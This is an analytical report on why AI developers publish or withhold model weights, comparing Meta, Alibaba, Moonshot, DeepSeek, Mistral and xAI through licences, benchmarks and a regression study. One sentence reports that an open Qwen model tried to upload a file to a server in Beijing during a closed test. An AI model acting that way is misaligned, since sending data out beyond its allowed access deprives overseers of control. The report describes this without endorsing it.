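Meta doesn't release the weights of all its weaker models either. Muse Ember, from November, is a small model for repetitive work that Meta trained with help from Muse Wonder Full. Ember scored 36 on Artificial Analysis's index, 20 points below Wonder Full's score in October. Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026) reports that Meta sells it through the API at $0.10 per million input tokens. Later that month, Meta put Ember, Wonder and Spark 1.3 on Google Cloud,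 where businesses can use them through managed APIs, according to Business Today's *Sundar Pichai welcomes Mark Zuckerberg's Meta AI models to Google Cloud*. Ember is far behind the leading models but is still a paid product, so a model's distance from the frontier seems to be only part of how Meta decides whether to release its weights.

### What Meta has said about withholding the weights

Meta did not explain in its launch post for Muse Spark why it was keeping the weights private. In a later interview with Bloomberg, Wang said the reason was that the model had set off high-risk warnings early in its training, "particularly around bio risk", according to Telecom Live's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy*. The worry is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Wang added that other laboratories were running into the same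 problem.

Meta's technical documents partly support him. The company approved Muse Spark on the basis that people would use it inside Meta's own products, and its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judges the remaining risk acceptable for "deployment within Meta AI" rather than for release in general. In a second report, on a mode that runs several copies of the model in parallel, Meta wrote that its tests of both versions without safeguards could not rule out "high risk" in the chemical and biological field. With safeguards, it rated the risk as moderate or lower.

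Those safeguards would have worked less well on downloaded weights. Meta had filtered dangerous material out of the training data, trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and added checks around the model in its own products. Anyone with the weights could skip the checks and train away the refusals. Only the filtering would be hard to undo, though a determined person might be able to add back some of the missing knowledge. "Could not rule out" is a cautious standard. It is a reason to hesitate before an irreversible release, but it doesn't mean that Meta found Muse Spark capable of helping someone build a weapon.

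Muse Spark Open weakens the safety explanation. It is based on version 1.2, a later model in the same line, and Meta published it only six months after withholding the first. Meta said the open version had received extra safety training and met its framework's thresholds for release. That may be true, but Meta did not explain in its announcement how the extra training would survive fine-tuning by someone who wanted to remove it. OpenAI had tested gpt-oss for this by training the model to misbehave, and Meta described no similar test. Meta might also have judged the added risk smaller in October because strong Chinese models were already available, though it has not given this as its reason.

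Money is another plausible reason for the decision in April, but this is an inference, because Meta hasn't said that it withheld Muse Spark to protect revenue. The Decoder pointed out that Meta's enormous spending on AI would eventually have to pay for itself, and *Life After Llama* saw the private API preview as preparation for competing for business customers. At launch, Meta offered the model for free in its apps and had no paid API to protect, so any commercial motive must have depended on sales it expected later.

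By October, Meta was selling Muse Wonder through its API and reserving Wonder Full for subscribers. Its shares rose about 4% on the day it launched the models, according to KSL's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI*. In 2024 Zuckerberg could say that giving away Llama cost Meta no sales, but publishing Muse Wonder's weights could cost it sales, because cloud companies could then offer the model to Meta's customers.

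## Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Mistral and xAI: different choices behind the leaders

By November 2026, Meta was selling its best models and publishing the weights of an older one. That same month, Alibaba withheld the weights of its new flagship, three months after publishing those of the previous one. Two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, kept publishing the weights of their strongest models. Mistral withheld its flagship's weights in 2024 but later went back to publishing them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published the weights of an old model long after replacing it.

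### Alibaba's flagships, model by model

Two accounts disagree about when Alibaba started withholding the weights of its Qwen models, and the release record supports neither. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) calls Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, the first major Qwen model to launch without open weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the November 2026 model with "earlier Qwen flagships", implying that those were open.

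| Leading Qwen model | Launch | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | Withheld |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | Published, Apache 2.0 licence |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Withheld |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | April 2026 | Withheld |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Mid-2026 | Withheld |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Published in a reduced version, custom licence |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Withheld |

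When Qwen2.5-Max launched, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it was closed, unlike the other Qwen models, and available only through Alibaba's API and chat website. A week later, Alibaba (2025) itself called the model "proprietary" when announcing its seventh-place ranking on Chatbot Arena (now Arena). DeepSeek had published the weights of R1 in the same month that Qwen2.5-Max launched, but having a strong open competitor didn't stop Alibaba from keeping its own best model closed.

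Three months later Alibaba did release the weights of a model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, that its Qwen team called a flagship in the release post. In July 2025 Ye Jieping, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, claimed that Qwen had achieved "full-scale and full-modality open-sourcing", according to China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025). The claim fairly described the range of sizes and media that Alibaba's open models covered, but Qwen2.5-Max was still closed.

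With Qwen3-Max, Alibaba then went back to keeping its top model closed and releasing the weights of smaller ones. Qwen3-Max had more than a trillion parameters, over four times as many as the open flagship from April. The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date* reports that a preview had already reached third place on Arena's text ranking, ahead of one version of GPT-5. Alibaba still published the weights of a large model for images and video that month, with 235 billion parameters.

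The split became more visible in the spring of 2026. Within three days Alibaba launched an upgraded image generator, the multimodal model Qwen3.5-Omni, and Qwen3.6-Plus, all without releasing their weights. Jordamøn reports that Alibaba told developers it would keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes". *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a continuing shift from open to closed models. It lists two more closed models, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max, and two open ones with 27 billion and 35 billion parameters.

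Alibaba withheld the weights of all its Max models from the start, so its video generators are a better example of a move from open to closed releases. Alibaba published versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its Wan model under Apache 2.0, and people downloaded them more than 30 million times. It then offered versions 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7 only as a paid service. More than 100 developers supported a public request for the weights of 2.5, but by April 2026 Alibaba had not released them.

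### Qwen3.8-Max: an open flagship with conditions

DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* confirms that Alibaba had not released downloadable weights for any Max model before Qwen3.8-Max. On 16 July 2026, Moonshot launched a very strong model, Kimi K3, and promised to publish its weights. Three days later Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max and made the same promise, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3* (2026). Alibaba fully launched the model on 2 August and published its weights within a week.

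The open version does less than the hosted version Alibaba sells. According to Qwen, the open version accepts only text, while the hosted one also accepts images. Users can't turn off the long chain of reasoning that the open version produces before it answers. The hosted version has built-in tools and by default accepts prompts of up to a million tokens, about four times the open model's normal limit. Someone who wanted to check a screenshot or get a quick answer would still have a reason to pay Alibaba.

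Qwen3.8-Max was still close to the frontier. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's claim that the model narrowly beat Kimi K3 on important benchmarks. Artificial Analysis put it slightly behind, with 58 points on its index against 60 for K3. It ranked fifth among all models and second among open-weight ones. Its closed predecessor, Qwen3.7-Max, scored 47.

Alibaba withheld the weaker model and published the stronger one, which is the opposite of the supposed pattern if "near the frontier" means absolute capability. The pattern fits better if it means a lead over open models. K3's weights had been public for less than two weeks when Alibaba released its own, and K3 scored higher. Because a very strong open model was already available, Alibaba gave up less by releasing its model than it would have by being first.

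Alibaba published a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, under Apache 2.0, but wrote its own licence for the large one. Under that licence, a business that runs a "model as a service" or an "AI work assistant" must obtain a separate licence if its revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 months, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model.

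These terms are probably connected to a plan that leaked the same week. TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026), relaying a Chinese report of 7 August, says Alibaba wanted a share of the revenue that large companies made with its next open-weight model. Until then, companies had generally paid nothing to run most of its open models in their own data centres. Alibaba had not settled the percentage. A separate licence is the obvious place for such a charge, but the reported licence terms don't include a percentage, and what any company has agreed to pay isn't public.

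Alibaba had already set conditions for big companies in an earlier Qwen licence, which is listed in AboutCode's database of software licences. Anyone whose commercial product had more than 100 million monthly users had to request permission. That rule resembles Meta's for Llama and would have affected very few firms. The 2026 threshold of $50 million in revenue applies to much smaller companies, but only in two lines of business.

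### Moonshot: flagship weights within two weeks

Moonshot, founded in Beijing in 2023, has published the weights of its strongest models since Kimi K2 in July 2025. K2 had a trillion parameters and used 32 billion of them to process each token. According to The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek*, it solved 65.8% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, just behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 54.6%.

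K3 was almost three times as large. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes it as the company's most capable model to date, so Moonshot wasn't publishing a weaker model to advertise a better one. The company sold access through its API from 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. It also released a 47-page technical report and some of the software it uses to run the model efficiently, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Meta and Google disclosed less about their closed flagships.

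How Moonshot reached this level is disputed. Anthropic and US officials have accused it of training K3 on the outputs of closed American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. If they are right, K3's capability depended partly on models whose developers had withheld the weights, because customers can still collect a closed model's answers and train on them.

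Moonshot repeated the sequence in the autumn. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* confirms that the weights appeared on a Wednesday, which matches the promised date. The model was therefore available only from Moonshot for 12 days. By comparison, Stability AI kept Stable Diffusion 3 behind its API for eight weeks and then released only the medium size.

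Moonshot's licences have become stricter as its models have improved. Moonshot released K2 under the MIT licence, a short and very permissive standard text, plus one condition. Any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display "Kimi K2" prominently. Moonshot used the same condition for K2.5 in January 2026, according to licence text quoted by commenters in *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News.

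K3's licence added a requirement for companies that sell access to the model. They must reach an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits Moonshot with consistently calling K3 "open weight" and not "open source". K3.1 Pro has the same two licence conditions.

Moonshot's restriction exempts end-user products that build the model into particular features, and services that only pass requests to someone else's copy of the model. Alibaba's licence sets a higher revenue threshold but also covers work assistants. Three hypothetical companies illustrate the difference.

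| Company | Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company that sells access to the model, $30 million yearly revenue | Needs an agreement with Moonshot | Free |
| Programming assistant with the model built in, $60 million yearly revenue | Probably free | Probably needs a licence from Alibaba |
| Shopping app with the model built in, 150 million monthly users | Must display the model's name | Must credit the model |

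Cursor is a real example of the second company. Thorbecke reports in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* that in March 2026 the programming-tool company, valued at $29.3 billion a few months earlier, revealed that it had built its Composer 2 model partly on Kimi K2.5. Under K3's terms, a company like Cursor might still owe Moonshot only a visible credit. Moonshot seems mainly concerned about cloud companies that would sell the same thing it does.

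On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, already offered the model from seven providers. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Publishing the weights gave customers alternatives to Moonshot, but it didn't immediately start a price war. Moonshot later priced K3.1 Pro a third lower than K3.

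### Qwen4-Max against an open rival

Alibaba resumed withholding its flagship model's weights on 16 November 2026, when it launched Qwen4-Max through its API and its own apps. It said in its press release that "open-weight, smaller-scale models" from the same series would follow soon. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) notes that Alibaba gave no names, sizes, licence or date for these models.

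K3.1 Pro's weights had been public for 12 days by then, so comparing the two models is a good test of whether Alibaba closed its model because it had moved ahead. Alibaba said Qwen4-Max beat K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on coding benchmarks, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Alibaba's own launch charts are less favourable. DeepSWE tests software engineering, and Terminal-Bench tests whether a model can complete practical tasks by typing commands into a computer.

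| Test, as reported by Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 74.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 48.5 | 67.2 | 59.6 |

Qwen4-Max was 0.2 points ahead of K3.1 Pro on the first test and almost 19 points behind on the second. The 0.2-point lead is not meaningful, because scores on these tests depend heavily on the software and settings the tester uses to run the model. Alibaba reported a DeepSWE score of 56.6 for Qwen3.8-Max in August and 69.3 in November. On Terminal-Bench, Moonshot measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4, nearly seven points above Alibaba's figure for the same model.

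The 19-point deficit is harder to dismiss, because a company that tunes its tests usually does so in its own favour. Alibaba also gave K3.1 Pro a slightly higher score than the 65.7 that Moonshot itself had reported. No independent tester had confirmed any of these results at launch.

Two coding tests can't establish which model is better overall. Alibaba also reported gains on Work360, its internal test of professional tasks, where the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67. Still, Alibaba withheld the weights of a model that did not clearly lead the best open one in the field Alibaba advertised as its strength. This is a counterexample to the idea that developers stop releasing weights when they pull ahead of open models, although Alibaba may have thought its lead was larger than its charts show.

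Withholding Qwen4-Max's weights may also have protected a cheaper way of running a model, even if the model's answers were no better than a rival's. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, as many as its predecessor, but uses 71 billion per token, a quarter fewer. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, compared with $2 and $10 for K3.1 Pro. Alibaba says it achieved this by changing several parts of the network's design. It has not published a technical report explaining how, but anyone with the weights could inspect the design.

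Safety may also have been a reason for withholding the weights, though Alibaba is not reported to have said so. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a closed environment. Alibaba then removed training data that could make Qwen4-Max better at cyberattacks, and trained the model not to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

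Moonshot took a precaution similar to Alibaba's and still released the model's weights. It removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training, and reports that the released version solved 81% of the problems on a hard security test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. The restrictions had some effect, but 81% is still a lot of capability to release if the test measures anything dangerous. Since the two companies made different decisions about weights, the precautions alone don't explain Alibaba's decision.

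### DeepSeek's permissive licence

After Alibaba's closed releases in April 2026, Thorbecke called DeepSeek's next model the real test of whether Chinese developers would stay open. She expected them to mix open and closed models. She thought they were unlikely to abandon open releases completely, partly because the government supported such releases and so much of the industry had built on them. She added that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had always kept its models closed, so China never had a single policy.

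DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, with no user or revenue thresholds. It also explicitly allowed people to train other models on R1's outputs, which Stability AI's 2024 licence forbade for competing foundation models. R1's terms were looser than those for DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on. DeepSeek had released V3's weights a month earlier under its own licence, which prohibited a list of uses.

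DeepSeek kept to the MIT licence through its main releases of 2025. In April 2026 it launched V4 in two versions, the large V4 Pro and the smaller Flash, and published the weights of both under the same licence. DeepSeek therefore passed Thorbecke's test, at least with that release. It is the clearest case of a developer that came close to the frontier and became more permissive, since R1 was nearer to OpenAI's best reasoning models than any earlier open-weight model.

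The Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of leading GLM models such as GLM-5.1, but offered GLM-5-Turbo, a faster variant for multi-step tasks, only as a service.

### Mistral: closed in 2024, open again by stages

Mistral's first releases were as permissive as DeepSeek's. The company published Mistral 7B in September 2023 and Mixtral 8x7B in December, both under Apache 2.0. In February 2024 it launched a much stronger model, Mistral Large, through its own API and Microsoft's cloud service, but did not release the weights. The same day, it announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a small investment.

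In the scores that developers published for the academic test MMLU, Mixtral got about 71%, roughly level with Llama 2 at 69%. Mistral Large got 81%, about ten points ahead of the open models and five behind GPT-4. Mistral had moved closer to the frontier and further ahead of the open models, and it withheld the weights. No other developer's change fits the supposed pattern so neatly, but Mistral Large was also the first model Mistral hoped to sell to large companies, so it would have been a natural one to keep private anyway.

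The lead did not last. On 24 July 2024, the day after Meta published the largest Llama 3.1, Mistral released Mistral Large 2 with downloadable weights. Mistral reported a score of 84% on MMLU, while Meta reported 88.6% for its model. Mistral must have decided to release the weights before Llama 3.1 came out, but it had known for months that Meta was training a very large open model.

Mistral Large 2 was only a partial return to open release. Its licence let people examine and modify Mistral's best model for research and other non-commercial use, but companies had to buy a licence to use it in their business, much as Stability AI required in the same period.

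In May 2025 Mistral launched Mistral Medium 3 without public weights, while continuing to publish smaller models under Apache 2.0. In December 2025 it published Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model, under the same licence, which gave businesses free use of a flagship for the first time since Mixtral. Several Chinese developers already offered stronger open models by then, so Mistral no longer had a lead over open models when it released the weights.

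Mistral previewed the next version, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026. A public release of its weights is unconfirmed. The preview alone is not evidence of another closure, since Moonshot also let customers try K3 and K3.1 Pro before it published their weights.

### xAI: publishing a model after replacing it

xAI has promised to publish its Grok models once it has moved on to better ones. This isn't staged release, because xAI's timetable depends on its next product and not on signs of misuse.

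| Model | First offered | What Musk promised | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | In March 2024: within the week | 17 March 2024 |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | In February 2025: within a few months, once Grok 3 was stable. In early August 2025: the following week | 23 August 2025 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | In August 2025: in about six months | Unconfirmed |

xAI's first release didn't quite follow the rule, because Grok-1 was still the company's current model when it published the weights under Apache 2.0, though it announced Grok-1.5 less than two weeks later. The weights came from the end of pre-training, before xAI had fine-tuned the model for conversation, so people who downloaded them did not get the chatbot that xAI's customers used. A few weeks before the release, Musk had sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission, and critics had asked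 why his own company's model was closed.

xAI released Grok-2's weights in August 2025, a year after the model's launch. Musk had set a condition for the release when he launched Grok 3 that February, and the "a few months" he mentioned became six. xAI had launched Grok 4 by then, so the public received a model two generations old. Musk called it Grok 2.5 and described it as the company's best model of the previous year.

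Grok-2's licence was also tighter than Grok-1's. xAI wrote its own terms, which forbid using Grok-2 to train other large models, except by fine-tuning Grok-2 itself. xAI was restricting competitors' use of a model it had already superseded, in the same month that OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0.

By Musk's estimate, xAI would release Grok 3's weights around February 2026. Unless that release is confirmed, Grok-2 is the only example of xAI publishing a model after replacing it, which is weak evidence that it does so regularly.

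A developer that waits a year to release a model's weights gives away little commercially. Open models are only months behind the frontier, so they are likely to match a leading model well before it is a year old. In August 2025, people who wanted to run a capable model themselves had better choices than Grok-2, including DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Researchers still benefited, because they could examine how a former flagship worked and repeat experiments on it after xAI had switched it off.

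Meta did something similar with Muse Spark Open, but took only about nine weeks to publish the promised weights. Delays of that length matter more to users than xAI's because the weights are still useful when they arrive. In both cases the developer chose the date, and no outsider could enforce a promise made in an interview or a post.

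## Does openness recede near the frontier? The cases and the statistics together

When xAI released Grok-2's weights in August 2025, the model was about 19 points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and 15 behind the best open-weight model. Six months earlier, xAI had withheld the weights of Grok 3, which was within four points of the frontier. Those two decisions fit the claim that a developer shares less as it gets closer to the frontier. Alibaba's decisions that year don't fit it, because the company withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max, which scored six points below an open-weight rival, and three months later released those of a better model.

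### The cases on one scale

Epoch AI lists release dates alongside its scores, so most of these language models can be compared with the others available when they came out. The table gives each model's distance from the frontier and its lead over the best open-weight model, in rounded index points. That open-weight model can be one of the developer's own earlier releases. A negative lead means the public could already download something better. A step counts as reversed if the developer later loosened the rule or published the weights of a newer flagship.

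| Developer and step | Date | What it restricted | Distance from the frontier | Lead over open models | Later reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 | February 2019 | Weights of the full model | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, November 2019 |
| OpenAI, GPT-3 | June 2020 | Weights | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | March 2023 | Weights and technical details | 0 | 17 | No |
| Google, PaLM | April 2022 | Weights | Unknown | Unknown | No |
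| Google, research papers | February 2023 | Publication | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Stability AI, new licences | December 2023 | Commercial use | Unknown | Unknown | Partly, July 2024 |
| Stability AI, Stable Diffusion 3 | April 2024 | Weights of the larger versions | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, October 2024 |
| Mistral, Mistral Large | February 2024 | Weights | 5 or more | 3 | Partly, July 2024 |
| Mistral, Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | Weights | 12 | −4 | Yes, December 2025 |
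| Alibaba, Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | Weights | 9 | −6 | Yes, April 2025 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Weights | 5 | −1 | Partly, August 2026 |
| Alibaba, Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Weights | Unknown | Unknown | Not so far |
| xAI, Grok 3 | February 2025 | Weights | 4 | −1 | Unknown |
| Meta, Muse Spark | April 2026 | Weights and technical details | 3 | 5 | Partly, October 2026 |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Some commercial use | Unknown | Unknown | No |
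| Meta, Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | No new restriction | 1 | 3 | Not applicable |
| DeepSeek, R1 | January 2025 | No new restriction | 3 | 7 | Not applicable |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | No new restriction | 6 | 2 | Not applicable |

Most of the unknown cells are for older language models and image generators, which have no comparable scores. Google's rule about papers applied to research in general, so there is no single model to score.

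The known figures are rough too. Epoch AI's range for Qwen3-Max, for example, is almost 20 points wide. The scores also date from May 2026, whereas a developer deciding in 2024 had only its own tests and guesses about what rivals were about to release. The distance given for Mistral Large is a minimum, because OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo was already out but has no score. GPT-4's lead is measured against the first LLaMA, which Meta had officially offered only to researchers.

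### Which cases fit

Mistral's behaviour in 2024 fits this pattern best. It published Mixtral, which was less than a point ahead of the next open-weight model, but withheld Mistral Large, which was three points ahead. In July, when Meta published a stronger open model, Mistral partly reversed course with Mistral Large 2. That reversal is more informative than the earlier closure, because a company that simply wanted to sell its best model would have had the same reason to keep Mistral Large 2 private. OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 followed the same pattern, although nobody can quantify it.

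Meta's last step also fits the pattern. Llama 4 Maverick was 12 points behind the frontier and seven below the best open-weight model. Muse Spark was three points behind the frontier and five above the best open-weight model, GLM-5.1.

Several other cases fit only loosely:

- OpenAI kept GPT-3 and GPT-4 closed while they were well ahead of open models, but it didn't release GPT-3 once open models had caught up. It had also been at the frontier with GPT-2, so its distance from the frontier can't explain why it later became more restrictive.
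- Stability claimed to match the best image generators when it put Stable Diffusion 3 behind an API. It had already tightened its licences months before, for weak models as well as strong ones.
- Moonshot added conditions to its licence as its models improved, but anyone can still download the weights.
- Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max just after Moonshot had published a slightly stronger model, which is what the claim predicts. Its other decisions mostly go the other way.

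DeepSeek's R1 is the clearest case against the claim that openness recedes near the frontier. Its seven-point lead was larger than Muse Spark's, yet DeepSeek released it under a more permissive licence than its predecessor's. Llama 3.1 is nearly as strong a counterexample. On Epoch AI's figures, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large had the same lead over open models, 3.3 points, and came out five months apart, but only Meta released its model's weights.

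The claim also fails in the other direction, because developers withheld models that had no lead to protect. Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen3-Max and Mistral Medium 3 all scored below open-weight models that people could already download. In Qwen3-Max's case, the better open model was Alibaba's own, from two months earlier. Qwen2.5-Max offers a partial defence of the claim, because the open model that outscored it, R1, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, while Qwen2.5-Max answered directly. But Qwen2.5-Max was only level with DeepSeek-V3, the best open model of its own kind, so it still had no lead. Google's rule on papers doesn't fit the claim either, since Google introduced it after falling behind OpenAI in products.

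### Why famous closures mislead

People who argue that openness recedes near the frontier usually start with GPT-4 and Muse Spark. Both are real examples, but relying on them biases the answer because of how they became well known.

Suppose that developers with a history of publishing weights launch 40 flagship models, 20 near the frontier and 20 far behind it. They withhold the weights of ten in each group, so nearness to the frontier makes no difference. Reporters write more about powerful models than mediocre ones, and they cover nine of the ten closures near the frontier but only two of the ten far behind it. Someone who collects closures from the news will find 11, and because of the uneven coverage, nine of those (82%) will be near the frontier, rather than half.

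Something like this has happened with Alibaba, where Jordamøn's account overlooked the closure of Qwen2.5-Max, a weaker model than the later Qwen3-Max.

A second bias comes from looking only at closures. If every example is a developer that closed, the cases can't show whether developers near the frontier close more often than others. Adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and Llama 3.1 helps, but they are famous too, for staying open. The proportion of rows in the table that fit the claim is therefore weak evidence of how often it holds. A fair test, which nobody appears to have run, would start with every developer that had published a flagship's weights by some date, then follow each one's later flagships, whether or not they drew attention.

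### Habibi's regression

The closest thing to a systematic test is the regression in Habibi (January 2025). It uses a catalogue kept by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models and includes the 86 models with a reported or estimated MMLU score.

MMLU tests broad academic knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions, so random guessing scores about 25 out of 100. Habibi took scores from public leaderboards and developers' reports, using the version of the test that shows a model five worked examples before it answers. Over the period studied, the best scores rose from not much better than guessing to nearly 90.

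The regression estimates how the chance that a developer publishes a model's weights varies with the model's characteristics:

*y* = *α* + *β*(*Q* − *Q*\*) + *γX* + *ε*

Here *y* is 1 if the developer published the weights and 0 if it didn't. *Q* − *Q*\* is the lead over open models, measured in MMLU points. *X* stands for other characteristics, such as whether the developer is a for-profit company, and *ε* for everything the equation leaves out. The main quantity of interest, *β*, is the change in the probability of release for each extra point of lead. Habibi's economic theory predicts a negative *β*.

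Habibi ran the regression four times, adding one characteristic each time. The figures in brackets are standard errors. As a rule of thumb, the data are compatible with values within about two standard errors of the estimate.

| | Lead only | With absolute quality | With for-profit status | With Big Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over open models, per point | −0.011 (0.002) | −0.011 (0.003) | −0.010 (0.003) | −0.010 (0.003) |
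| Absolute quality, per point | | −0.000 (0.003) | 0.000 (0.003) | 0.000 (0.003) |
| For-profit developer | | | −0.138 (0.052) | −0.178 (0.060) |
| Big Tech developer | | | | 0.210 (0.094) |
| Share of variation explained (R²) | 0.312 | 0.312 | 0.339 | 0.372 |
| Number of models | 86 | 86 | 86 | 86 |

Suppose two models came out when the best open-weight model scored 50. If one scored 55 and the other 75, the second's lead would be 20 points larger. Multiplying 20 by 0.010 or 0.011 gives a chance of release that is 20 to 22 percentage points lower. If the first model had a 60% chance of release, the second would have about a 38% to 40% chance. Given the standard error in the last column, the true difference could plausibly be from about 8 to 32 points.

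The main result, in the second row, is that absolute quality adds almost nothing once the regression includes the lead. Its coefficient is zero to three decimal places, the coefficient for the lead barely changes, and the share of variation explained stays at 0.312. A model that scores 45 when the best open model scores 35 is about as likely to end up open as one that scores 80 when the best open model scores 70.

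The evidence better supports the claim that developers tend to withhold models that are well ahead of what is already public than the popular claim that they stop releasing weights as their models get more powerful. But the estimate of zero effect for absolute quality has a standard error of 0.003, so a 20-point difference in absolute quality could still raise or lower the chance of release by about 12 percentage points.

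For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to publish a model than others with the same lead and quality. Google, Meta and Microsoft, grouped as "Big Tech", were 21 points more likely to publish than other for-profit companies. Adding the two effects makes them about three points more likely to publish than non-profit developers, a very small difference.

### What the regression leaves open

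Habibi's regression measures a model's lead over open models, so it doesn't directly test whether openness recedes near the frontier. A model's lead over open models can differ sharply from its distance from the frontier. When Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023, it was about ten points above the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index and six below GPT-4.

A more serious problem is that Habibi pooled models from different developers, so the result could arise even if no company had ever changed its policy. The reported table adjusts for two broad types of developer but includes no developer-specific effects, which would compare each company only with itself. Anthropic, for example, kept the weights private both for Claude 2, when it was behind, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored higher than any other model on Epoch AI's index when it launched in June 2024. Each strong Claude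 model in a pooled sample makes it look as though leading causes developers to stop releasing weights, but Anthropic can't be used to test that claim because it has never released the weights of any Claude model.

Even developer-specific effects wouldn't show whether a developer becomes more closed as it nears the frontier. Google's smaller, open models score lower than its closed flagships, so its releases within a single year would show a negative relationship between lead and openness even if its division between open and closed products never changed. Following only flagships would avoid this problem, but the regression counts small models and flagships equally.

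The data have other weaknesses. Some scores are estimates, and Habibi acknowledges that better models are more likely to have a score. The standard errors allow for uneven scatter in the data, but the table lists no adjustment for several models coming from one company. One company's decisions are unlikely to be independent, so the 86 models probably contain less information than 86 separate decisions would. Even the fullest version of the regression leaves more than 60% of the variation unexplained.

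Applying the coefficients to current models would also be a mistake. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 88.6 out of 100 on MMLU in July 2024, so no later model can beat it by more than 11.4 points, and the 20-point difference in the worked example can no longer occur.

Habibi's paper is dated 22 January 2025, two days after DeepSeek released R1, so it does not cover most of the releases that now matter. Epoch AI's scores allow a crude check on 11 prominent language models released from January 2025 to April 2026. Six had closed weights at launch: Qwen2.5-Max, Grok 3, Mistral Medium 3, GPT-5, Qwen3-Max and Muse Spark. Their average lead over open models was −0.5 points. The other five, R1, Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, averaged −0.7. The difference is negligible, whereas Habibi's result would suggest a clearly higher figure for the closed models. This is weak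 evidence, because 11 well-known models are not a fair sample and the result depends heavily on R1. Without R1, the open group's average falls to −2.5, which partly restores the expected pattern.

### How far open models trail

The measured gap between the best open-weight models and the frontier has grown only a little, although one might expect it to keep widening if developers reliably stopped releasing weights as they caught up. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by three months on average. Its May 2026 estimate, covering releases since January, was four months.

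In points, the two estimates were about seven and eight, but they can't be compared reliably because Epoch AI's scale has changed. The 2025 edition likened its seven-point gap to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which are less than three points apart in the 2026 edition. Months are the safer unit, and a change of one month is small given how irregularly developers release models. Open-weight models are further behind on some individual skills. In September 2026, Epoch AI found them about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and its estimate for cyber tasks the following month was similar.

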